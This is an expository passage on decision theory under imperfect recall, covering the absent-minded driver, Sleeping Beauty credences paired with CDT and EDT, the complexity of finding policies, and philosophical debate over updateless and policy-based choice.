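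A game without perfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in randomised policies. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always chooses left, the goalkeeper will jump left, but if she tosses a coin each time, half her shots fail whatever the goalkeeper does, because her choices don't match. The game does have an equilibrium if lotteries over policies are allowed, in which she chooses left both times with probability one half, and right both times otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such lotteries because following one would require a form of memory.

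A lottery over policies is never better than the best policy in it, since its expected utility is an average of theirs. A randomised policy can be better than every deterministic one, but only if the agent can face the same observation twice in one course of events. If no observation can repeat, then with the agent's other responses held fixed, its expected utility is linear in the probabilities it gives to the actions at any one observation, so it loses nothing by always taking the best action there. Repeating this for each observation gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good. If an observation can repeat, the payoff might require one action the first time and a different one the second, which a randomised policy can produce but a deterministic one cannot. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this kind of forgetting absent-mindedness in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems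 with Imperfect Recall*.

### Copies with identical observations

Two copies of an agent can face the same difficulty at the same time. In the game where they received the numbers 1 and 2, a deterministic policy could make them return different letters. Suppose instead that both observe x, and again earn $10 each if one returns A and the other returns B.

Under any deterministic policy, both copies return π(x) and earn nothing. A lottery over policies doesn't help if both copies follow the function drawn, since they still return the same letter. But if each copy independently returns A with probability q, their expected total is

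20 × 2q(1 − q)

This is greatest at q = ½, where it is $10, half the prize. Independent draws from a shared distribution cannot do better.

The copies now share a distribution, but each draws its own action from it. If the agent supposes that its function returns a different distribution on x, both copies' distributions change. But the action one copy draws gives no information about the action the other draws.

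The type X → Δ(A) does not guarantee that the draws are independent. If both copies use the same pseudorandom number generator with the same starting value, they will return the same letter and earn nothing. Conversely, if the copies draw their functions separately from a lottery over policies, they can win half the time. If we treat each copy's coin toss as part of its observation, the deterministic policy "A on heads, B on tails" also earns $10 on average, but the copies' observations are no longer always identical.

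*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example. A company installs a content recommendation system on many phones, which cannot communicate for a day, and wants to find out what users like. A deterministic policy would show everyone the same content and teach the company very little, so each phone should randomise.

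### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, one agent makes the same observation at two different times. A driver plans a late journey home along a road with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether they have already passed another.

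A driver who always exits gets 0 and one who always continues gets 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of exiting at the second is p(1 − p) and the chance of reaching the motel is p². The plan is therefore worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin gives 5/4, so even a suboptimal random policy can beat both deterministic ones.

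An updateless agent can use this formula directly. In FDT, one variable, the output of the agent's decision function, controls the choice at both exits. But if A contains only "continue" and "exit", the best output is "continue", which is worth 1. To get an expected payoff of 4/3, the function must return a probability of continuing instead of an action, and the agent must make a separate random draw at each exit.

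LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the problem resembles Newcomb's but has no predictor. Only the driver's poor memory connects the two choices.

The puzzle begins when the driver reaches an exit. Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. The driver seems equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 from continuing. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened and their preferences haven't changed. But the driver may then reason that anyone with this new plan would have taken the first exit, so this must be the first exit, and it is better to continue after all.

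Randomising does not remove the difficulty. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. The natural credence that this is the first exit is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If the driver now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, it appears to be worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is greatest at p = 1/3. The following table compares this change with changes at the current exit alone:

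| What the driver supposes | Value if at the first exit | Value if at the second exit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with probability 2/3 here and later | 4/3 | 2 | 8/5 |
| Continue with probability 1/3 here and later | 1 | 3 | 9/5 |
| Exit here, keep to 2/3 at the other exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue here, keep to 2/3 at the other exit | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

### Varying one exit or both

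A driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would get 1 on average, less than the original 4/3, even though the second row of the table seems to favour changing the plan. The calculation goes wrong by keeping the credence for the second exit at 2/5. If the function had returned 1/3 all along, the driver would have reached the second exit less often, and the credence would be only 1/4. The calculation changes the function's output at the current exit and at any later one, but uses the old probability for any earlier exit.

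Revising the credence to fit the new plan changes the best p again. The process settles at p = 4/9, the only plan that this reasoning would not lead the driver to change. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is still worse than the plan p = 2/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver should think differently when planning and when acting, but deny that there is any paradox. On their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there and must take what happens at the other exit as given. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5, as the last two rows of the table show, so the driver has no reason to depart from 2/3.

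Only p = 2/3 is stable, which supports the plan more strongly than indifference alone, since indifference would equally allow the driver to exit for certain. If the driver expects to continue with probability p at the other exit, and sets the credence accordingly, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). The driver therefore prefers to continue when p is below 2/3 and to exit when p is above it.

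Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves and proved that it never gives an agent a reason to abandon an optimal plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry likewise call the agreement between the two stages a general phenomenon.

The dispute is about what the driver should vary. Aumann and colleagues vary one instance of the choice, as CDT does. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should think that changing the present choice is no evidence about a later choice in identical circumstances. Similar reasoning leads EDT and FDT agents to cooperate with a twin. Varying the function at every exit, including earlier ones, also gives 2/3, because the driver is then maximising 4p − 3p² again. The disagreement with the original plan comes from varying some instances but not others.

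Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that we should formulate decision problems so that no observation occurs twice in one course of events. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach an exit first, who take each other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first. The original driver cannot achieve this, since he evaluates the same function at both exits and cannot distinguish them.

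A driver with a clock could tell the two exits apart, and could get a payoff of 4 by continuing at the first and leaving at the second. *Designer's Approach*, a chapter of course notes on control theory, considers an agent that forgets all its past observations and actions but may have a different rule for each moment. A designer chooses the rules in advance, working out how each one changes the probabilities of the agent's later situations. Deterministic rules are enough because the agent never uses the same rule twice.

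### Pairing decision theories with beliefs

The driver's credence of 3/5 is controversial, and the same controversy arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of each waking. Thirders say that, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of wakings follow heads over many repetitions. Halvers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

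Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) showed that each answer goes with a different decision theory. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper restates and proves their results. Let μ be a randomised policy, h a point at which the agent must act after observing x, and z a complete course of events. The two rules for belief are:

- Generalised thirding: P(at h, given x) = P(h | μ) divided by the expected number of times the agent observes x.
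- Generalised double halving: P(z, given x) = P(z | μ) divided by the probability that the agent observes x at least once. This applies only to courses of events in which x occurs.

CDT needs thirding and EDT needs double halving. To see why, suppose someone offers Sleeping Beauty a bet at each waking that wins a certain amount on heads and loses $1 on tails. An EDT agent assumes that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking, so tails costs her $2. A CDT agent counts only the present bet. With prizes of $1.10 and $3, accepting has the following values:

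| Theory and belief | Prize of $1.10 | Prize of $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the prior | −$0.45 | $0.50 |
| CDT with thirding | −$0.30 | $0.33 |
| CDT with halving | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| EDT with thirding | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |
| EDT with halving | −$0.45 | $0.50 |

CDT with halving accepts the first bet, which loses money on average. Piccione and Rubinstein used a bet of this kind to argue against halving. EDT with thirding rejects the second bet, which makes money, because it counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. The other two combinations agree with the prior about both bets. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows more generally that in games where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, thirders who follow CDT always maximise their prior expected payoff, while halvers who follow CDT sometimes don't.

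The driver case shows how the pairing works when payoffs aren't additive. Under double halving, an EDT driver at an exit considers complete journeys. Every journey includes an exit, so the probabilities are the same as they were at the start. The expected payoff from choosing p is therefore still 4p − 3p², and the driver chooses p = 2/3.

For CDT, let c and e be the probabilities of continuing and exiting, so that the plan is worth 4ce + c². Its slope is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3, both slopes are 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of exits the driver reaches, 5/3, gives 8/5, the value that Aumann and colleagues' approach gave for each action. In general, CDT's value for an action at x, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent observes x, equals the slope of the policy's expected utility with respect to that action's probability. UDT1.01 uses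 the same kind of slope to improve one response at a time.

Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an EDT equilibrium if the agent cannot do better by changing its response to any one observation, assuming it responds in the same way whenever that observation recurs. A policy is a CDT equilibrium if the agent cannot do better by departing from it on a single occasion. Every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but a policy can meet both conditions without being optimal.

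One of their examples separates all three. At one observation the agent chooses L, C or R, and at another it chooses X or Y. The expected utility is

5 · P(L) · P(R) · P(X) + P(R) · P(Y)

| Policy | Expected utility | Passes CDT's test | Passes EDT's test | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with probability ½ each, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

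An agent that always plays C gains nothing from changing its action once, because it must play both L and R to get the 5. The EDT test shows that randomising between L and R every time would help. But an agent that plays R and then Y would have to change its responses to both observations to do better, and neither test covers such a change. If no observation occurs twice in one course of events, the two equilibrium concepts coincide, though they can still lead to a bad policy, as with the forgetful person who leaves the key on the hook and then looks for it there.

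### Predictors as imperfect copies

So far, every connected choice has been an exact repetition of the same one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the approach to predictors and to agents that are merely similar. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time, one-boxing is worth $750,000 under the prior and two-boxing $251,000. We can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. A thirder then has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is better by

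1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

More complicated dependence may require several simulations. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when the agent cooperates with probability p. The same formula results if the twin runs three simulations of the agent, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. Cooper and colleagues also give a rule for belief that does not require imagined simulations. It works whenever the other party's probabilities vary smoothly with the agent's, and it ensures that the best policy is always among the policies that CDT allows.

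The CDT agent still differs from an FDT agent, because it believes that it is either the real agent or part of the prediction and that it affects only one of them, while an FDT agent supposes that its output changes both. The method fails in some problems where a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make a predictor's response jump, because no reasonable rule for belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy in those problems. It also requires independent draws at different times, so it doesn't cover two instances that share a coin.

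### How hard it is to find a good policy

With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Without perfect recall, Tewolde et al. (2023) show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is NP-hard even when there is only one observation, or when no observation repeats in any course of events. This is because expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, and every polynomial of this kind corresponds to some decision problem with imperfect recall.

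Equilibria are easier to find. The results in their 2023 and 2024 papers depend on how precise the answer must be:

| Goal | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | Polynomial time, if the number of actions per observation is bounded | PLS-complete, with the same restriction |
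| Find a CDT equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that local search can solve but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Without the restriction on the number of actions, finding an EDT equilibrium is probably hard even at moderate precision. CDT equilibria are also easier to check, because CDT requires comparing only single actions, whereas EDT requires comparing every way of randomising among them.

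These results describe the worst case, and problems with some kinds of forgetting are easier to solve. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, identify a new class of problems solvable in polynomial time. They do this by reordering the agent's actions, which turns each problem into an equivalent one with a simpler kind of forgetting. Their method does not apply to absent-minded agents.

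In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, including some about agents that cannot tell whether they are in a simulated test. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Methods that search only for CDT equilibria could handle much larger ones. The most successful was regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and favours the actions with the highest totals. It was often several orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and the policies it found were at least as good. On the larger problems, however, those policies are not guaranteed to be close to optimal, because a CDT equilibrium can be far worse than the best policy and the exact program could not find the best policy for comparison.

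## Is the policy the right thing to evaluate?

An algorithm that finds the best policy is useful only to an agent that has a reason to follow that policy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the policy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than the policy of refusing, but people dispute whether that is a reason to pay once the coin has landed tails.

### The argument from commitment

The main argument for following the best policy starts from what the agent would have committed itself to do. It has four premises:

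1. Before observing anything, an agent that could bind itself to any policy would choose π*, the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior.
2. Binding helps only by making the agent do π*(x) when it observes x.
3. An unbound agent that observes x can also do π*(x), because π*(x) is in A.
4. A rational agent does not need a device to make it do what it would have bound itself to do.

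It follows that a rational agent that observes x does π*(x), whether or not it ever made a commitment.

CDT agents often accept premise 1. A CDT agent that heard about counterfactual mugging before the toss would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay on tails. In Newcomb's problem, it would buy a device that forced it to one-box only if it could do so before the prediction, because binding itself later could not affect what is in the box. An agent that began to exist after the prediction never had a chance to commit, so anyone who applies the argument to such an agent must explain why it should act on a point of view it never had.

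Premise 2 is false when other people can see the device but not the agent's intentions. A signed contract reassures a lender who can't tell whether a borrower is honest, and an honest borrower without one may get no loan. The argument therefore works best for predictors that can tell what an unbound agent would do.

Premise 4 is the most controversial. An agent can reject it and still be consistent over time. Philosophers call an agent a sophisticated chooser if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated CDT agent knows that it will refuse on tails, so it never makes a plan to pay that it would later break. But it would still pay to replace itself with an agent that follows a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a defect. They argue that even followers of CDT and EDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would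 be strange if the correct theory were one they would want to hide from her.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne rejected premise 4 in 2004. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) calls their view the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she must leave Eden, a loss of 10. One more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so accepting each piece is better whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9.

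Accepting only the first n pieces would have been worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Accepting one more piece is always better, so no policy is best, but all of these policies are better than what Eve does. The case shows that agents that choose action by action can do badly even when there is no predictor.

If Eve could bind herself, CDT and EDT would both let her choose one of the better policies, so under the Binding Principle her exile does not count against them. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle, and compares it to an earlier one under which a theory's bad results did not count against it if they arose only for agents that could not randomise. Rejecting the Binding Principle removes a defence of CDT and EDT, but it does not prove premise 4, because both theories could be wrong without policy selection being right.

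### Two questions

William MacAskill thinks that "which action is best now?" and "which policy is best to have?" are different questions whose answers need not conflict. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares them to chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by consulting the definition of winning at every move.

MacAskill proposes global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, dispositions and anything else by their expected effects. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Being that sort of person may be better because other people can recognise cooperators, or because cooperating now leads to more opportunities later.

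Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is the search for the best action, with the agent treated as separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is the search for the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself. Agent theory is the search for the best agent to build, including its program and the machine that runs it. Wyeth asks why an environment should be able to respond to an agent's policy but not to its program. This is a good question because opponents in a program game can treat two programs differently even if both compute the same policy.

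MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure to follow. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other procedure would be better. Yudkowsky and Soares could call that problem unfair, but MacAskill adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is probably a collection of rough rules.

His main example against FDT is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She erred once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs,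 his principle that an agent certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the best outcome.

The best policy depends on whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, which MacAskill doesn't specify, as a commenter pointed out. If it does, a policy of taking Left despite the bomb leads to burning with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is then the better policy unless burning is worse than losing about $10²⁶. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, so a real agent that sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. The real agent's response to the bomb had no effect on the prediction, so the best policy is to take Right when it sees one.

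In the first version, the two answers are compatible as evaluations, but the agent can act on only one of them. Under global CDT, the agent should take Right, and it would have been better to be the sort of agent that takes Left.

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), proposes that we treat following the best policy as a way of cooperating with our past selves, instead of as part of decision theory. He says this gives the same recommendations and is less counterintuitive. One commenter said we should rule out a better account of rationality before conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Another held that the rational algorithm to choose does not output the rational act, and compared this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied disagreed and said he thinks the act that looks locally irrational is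 the correct one. So his proposal changes only how supporters of UDT should explain their view.

### What an agent can choose

A related objection is that an agent that has observed x can no longer choose a policy. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed is "not something you can choose". He also notes that most of the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from situations in which there is no blackmail to refuse.

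This objection depends on what counts as an option. Mullen (2018) argues that an option must be available to the agent both in fact and from its own perspective, and proposes that options are decisions. Brian Hedden had earlier argued that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at the time. On this account, an agent that sees a full box can decide to take one box or two. It can also decide what to do in future, but no decision it makes now can change what the predictor has already done.

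A supporter of UDT can accept all this. UDT returns an action the agent can perform, and it uses policies only to rank actions. Some rule consequentialists similarly judge an act by whether it conforms to the best set of rules, even though nobody can choose everyone's rules. The objection then becomes a demand for a reason to rank available actions by the value of an unavailable policy. Premise 4 is meant to supply that reason, so the objection rejects the conclusion of the argument from commitment more than it refutes the argument.

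Schwarz grants that an engineer might have reason to build agents that refuse blackmail, but suggests changing their preferences instead of their decision theory. An agent with enough pride would rather face ruin than pay. A prisoner who cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own never does worse by staying silent. Both agents still select actions in the same way, but with a different utility function U. Schwarz admits that such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but thinks that situations of that kind practically never arise.

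### Putting a procedure into a problem

In 2026, Abram Demski replied to the two-questions view. He distinguishes a decision problem from what he calls a decision-point, which consists of an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at one moment. When philosophers ask what someone who sees a full box should do, they describe a decision-point. Demski thinks we should also have to say how an agent could reach that point.

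Let K be the set of decision-points. A decision procedure is a function δ: K → A that returns an available action at each one. A decision problem takes a procedure and returns a probability distribution over what happens and how much utility results. If W is the set of worlds, its type is

(K → A) → Δ(W × ℝ)

A decision problem may call the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but has no access to its code. This setup resembles the earlier map from policies to distributions over histories, but a decision-point includes the agent's beliefs, so the problem can give the agent false beliefs.

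The transparent Newcomb problem is easy to write in this form:

1. Call δ at the decision-point where the agent sees a full box.
2. Fill the box with probability 0.99 if δ returned "one box", and with probability 0.01 otherwise.
3. Call δ at the decision-point that matches the actual contents, and pay the agent.

These steps work for any procedure, so we can compare procedures by their average payoffs.

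The smoking lesion problem is harder. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. The payoffs and the cancer rates (99% with the lesion and 1% without) are the same as before. An EDT agent that applies these statistics to itself reasons that 90% of smokers have the lesion. It values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000, so it abstains. A CDT agent sees that smoking adds $1,000 whether or not it has the lesion, so it smokes.

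Suppose everyone follows CDT. They all smoke, so only half of smokers have the lesion instead of 90%, and the statistics given to the agents are false of them. If everyone follows EDT, they all abstain, and the statistics are false again, so neither theory's procedure fits the problem as described.

### Two kinds of calibration

Demski calls a decision problem calibrated for a procedure if the procedure receives accurate beliefs when we put it into the problem. He gives two ways to make this precise:

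- Observation calibration: the beliefs at each decision-point match the true probabilities given that the agent's observation is real. Observations with probability zero are exempt.
- Subjective-state calibration: the beliefs match what is true across all the runs in which those beliefs occur, including runs where they occur only in a predictor's hypothetical.

Consider a procedure that takes both boxes when the second is full. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent really sees a full box in 1% of runs, and the box is indeed full in all of them. The problem is therefore observation-calibrated for this procedure. But the predictor calls the procedure with the belief "the box is full" in every run, and in 99% of runs the box is empty. The two conditions treat the examples differently:

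| Problem | Procedure | Observation-calibrated? | Subjective-state-calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Two-boxes when the box is full | Yes | No |
| Smoking lesion | CDT, which always smokes | No | No |

The transparent Newcomb problem satisfies the second condition if we replace "the box is full" with "the box appears to be full" and give the agent accurate probabilities of being real or hypothetical. An updateful agent can then have a reason to take one box, like the CDT agent that pays in counterfactual mugging because it may be the instance Omega is running. Observation calibration therefore favours UDT, while subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories.

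Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, though he says he might come to think the two are equally general. If we accept it and judge procedures by their average performance, one-boxing is better in the transparent Newcomb problem and paying is better in counterfactual mugging. But a defender of global CDT can accept all of this as an account of which procedure to have. The claim that average performance also determines which act is rational is close to the conclusion Demski set out to defend.

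Observation calibration is a problem for EDT. An agent with accurate beliefs about itself gives probability zero to actions it will not take, and EDT cannot evaluate those actions. One solution is to let the agent occasionally take each action by accident. If accidents are equally common with and without the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence of having it, so an EDT agent with calibrated beliefs smokes too.

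David Lewis argued that decision theory should also advise people who do not fully know themselves. Such a person could tend to smoke without knowing it, and the population's statistics might then apply to them. Demski replies that Lewis treats decision theory as advice, whereas someone designing an agent would not deliberately build in such a flaw. He concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken, and thinks a better theory would address when an agent can learn the truth about its situation.

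One commenter had the opposite intuition about the two examples. In the commenter's view, an imperfect correlation between smoking and cancer leaves the agent some freedom, whereas a perfect predictor makes it impossible to see a full box and take both. Demski's definition answers the second point, since the predictor can call the procedure at "full" even if the agent never really sees a full box. Another commenter noticed that Demski had mistakenly written that UDT recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty, although the best policy takes both boxes in that case.

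### Decisions that work against each other

Demski also argues by analogy with animals, whose parts serve common purposes. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent is likewise a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set those decisions against each other.

One version of this principle, based on Pareto-optimality, rules out a procedure if another would be better as judged from at least one decision-point and worse from none. In the symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. Always paying is better for the agent than always refusing, whether it has seen heads or tails, so the principle rules out always refusing.

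In the original version, however, the agent makes a choice only on tails. Refusing is better from that point of view, so the principle allows it. It also allows two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, because an agent certain the box is full regards one-boxing as a loss of $1,000.

Demski says the idea can also be formalised with an agent that may be uncertain what it cares about, including whether it cares about worlds that its observations have ruled out. An agent that cares only about the real world may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, while one that cares about all the worlds in its prior should pay. He says the details are unfinished. As it stands, the argument does not show that every agent should be updateless, because on this account the answer depends on what the agent cares about.

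Another difficulty is that the same reasoning might apply to separate people. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern discuss the claim that an agent's beliefs should cohere over time because incoherence has bad consequences. Groups also suffer when their members' beliefs fail to cohere, yet there is no general requirement for one person to agree with another. Easwaran and Stern conclude that there is no general requirement to cohere over time either, although there is pressure to do so in particular cases. A critic of Demski could extend this argument from beliefs to decisions. Two players who both defect do worse than two who cooperate, but CDT's defenders do not conclude that either player was irrational. Demski would have to show that an agent's earlier and later selves are more closely related than two such players.

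### Plans and dispositions

Philosophers defended choosing plans and dispositions long before UDT. Meacham mentions Edward McClennen and David Gauthier as sources of alternatives to standard decision theory.

McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would choose differently by looking only at what lies ahead. Consider the stranded traveller who gets a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay in town:

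| Type of chooser | Plan in the desert | What it would do in town | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Not pay | Stays in the desert |
| Sophisticated | Not pay | Not pay | Stays in the desert |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | Reaches town |

The naive chooser adopts the best plan without checking whether it would carry that plan out. Resolute choice gives the same verdict as UDT here. But in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed, so it has no earlier plan to stick to, and UDT still requires it to pay.

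Gauthier held that we should evaluate ways of deliberating and judge actions by whether they follow from a good one. By 1994 he had added the condition that an agent should carry out a plan only if it still expects to do better than it would have done without the plan. The traveller who pays in town meets this condition, since without the plan to pay they would have been left in the desert. The agent that lost the toss in counterfactual mugging does not meet it, since without a policy of paying it would have kept its $100, and neither does the agent that sees the bomb. Gauthier's condition therefore supports some of UDT's verdicts, but not the ones critics find hardest to accept.

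Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, is closer to UDT. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that picks an available act in every decision problem. The agent acts on the strategy it would have bound itself to at the start, even if it never made a plan and even if the strategy no longer benefits it.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. On some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. On others, an agent should act on a beneficial way of deliberating even if this sometimes conflicts with its current preferences. The first kind helps only an agent that has already made a plan, so UDT needs something more like the second.

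### Which prior?

Even if the agent should follow its best policy, it needs a prior to work out which policy that is. Demski acknowledges this drawback of UDT. UDT can define an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them, because a decision-point does not include the prior.

Suppose that in one problem the agent always meets Omega, and in another it is equally likely to meet No-mega, who rewards anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. An agent that meets Omega and sees tails is at the same decision-point in both problems, with the same beliefs and the same two actions. Paying is the better policy in the first problem, but in the second it is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. A procedure must return the same action at the same decision-point, so it cannot be optimal in both problems.

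EDT needs only the decision-point, while CDT also needs causal information. Demski suggests that an agent could carry its prior alongside its current beliefs. This is a small extra requirement if the agent has a fixed prior anyway, but a larger one if it can acquire concepts that its prior did not contain. He also asks which mathematical truths the prior should include.

MacAskill makes a less convincing objection to evaluating choices by the prior. Suppose an agent initially thinks it prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that it prefers hummus. MacAskill says the agent should still choose avocado if its choice is judged by the prior. Demski replies that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich the agent turns out to like. Nobody predicts or rewards the choice, so both premises of the original proof hold, and the best policy is to act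 on the new evidence.

### What later actions may depend on

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, argues that problems with the prior are worse when an agent deals with others like itself. An updateless agent can still learn, but it decides in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns, and how. It must make that decision using beliefs that may be poor.

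Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they each get 0, and if neither does, they each get −10. A driver who waits to see what the other does before responding will never crash. But an opponent who knows this can go straight and always win.

A driver who instead commits to one action, and believes that the other will swerve with probability q, has an expected payoff of 11q − 10 from going straight and q − 1 from swerving, so going straight is better when q is above 0.9. If both drivers start with q at 0.95, both commit to going straight and crash, even though each followed the best policy under its own prior. Thinking longer might have corrected their beliefs, but a driver may also fear that learning more about its opponent will make it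 swerve.

Soto argues that an agent doesn't avoid this difficulty by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use. If that choice depends on what the agent has learned, others may be able to exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has again decided in advance. UDT1.01 divides the decision among the agent's beliefs at different stages, but the agent still needs a rule for which stage controls which part of the decision.

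One commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on what they observe. Thinking would then never leave them worse off by their own standards, though they would lose some money in versions of counterfactual mugging where a mathematical fact replaces the coin flip. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also pointed out that other agents might not follow the same rule, and could gain by committing before they had thought things through.
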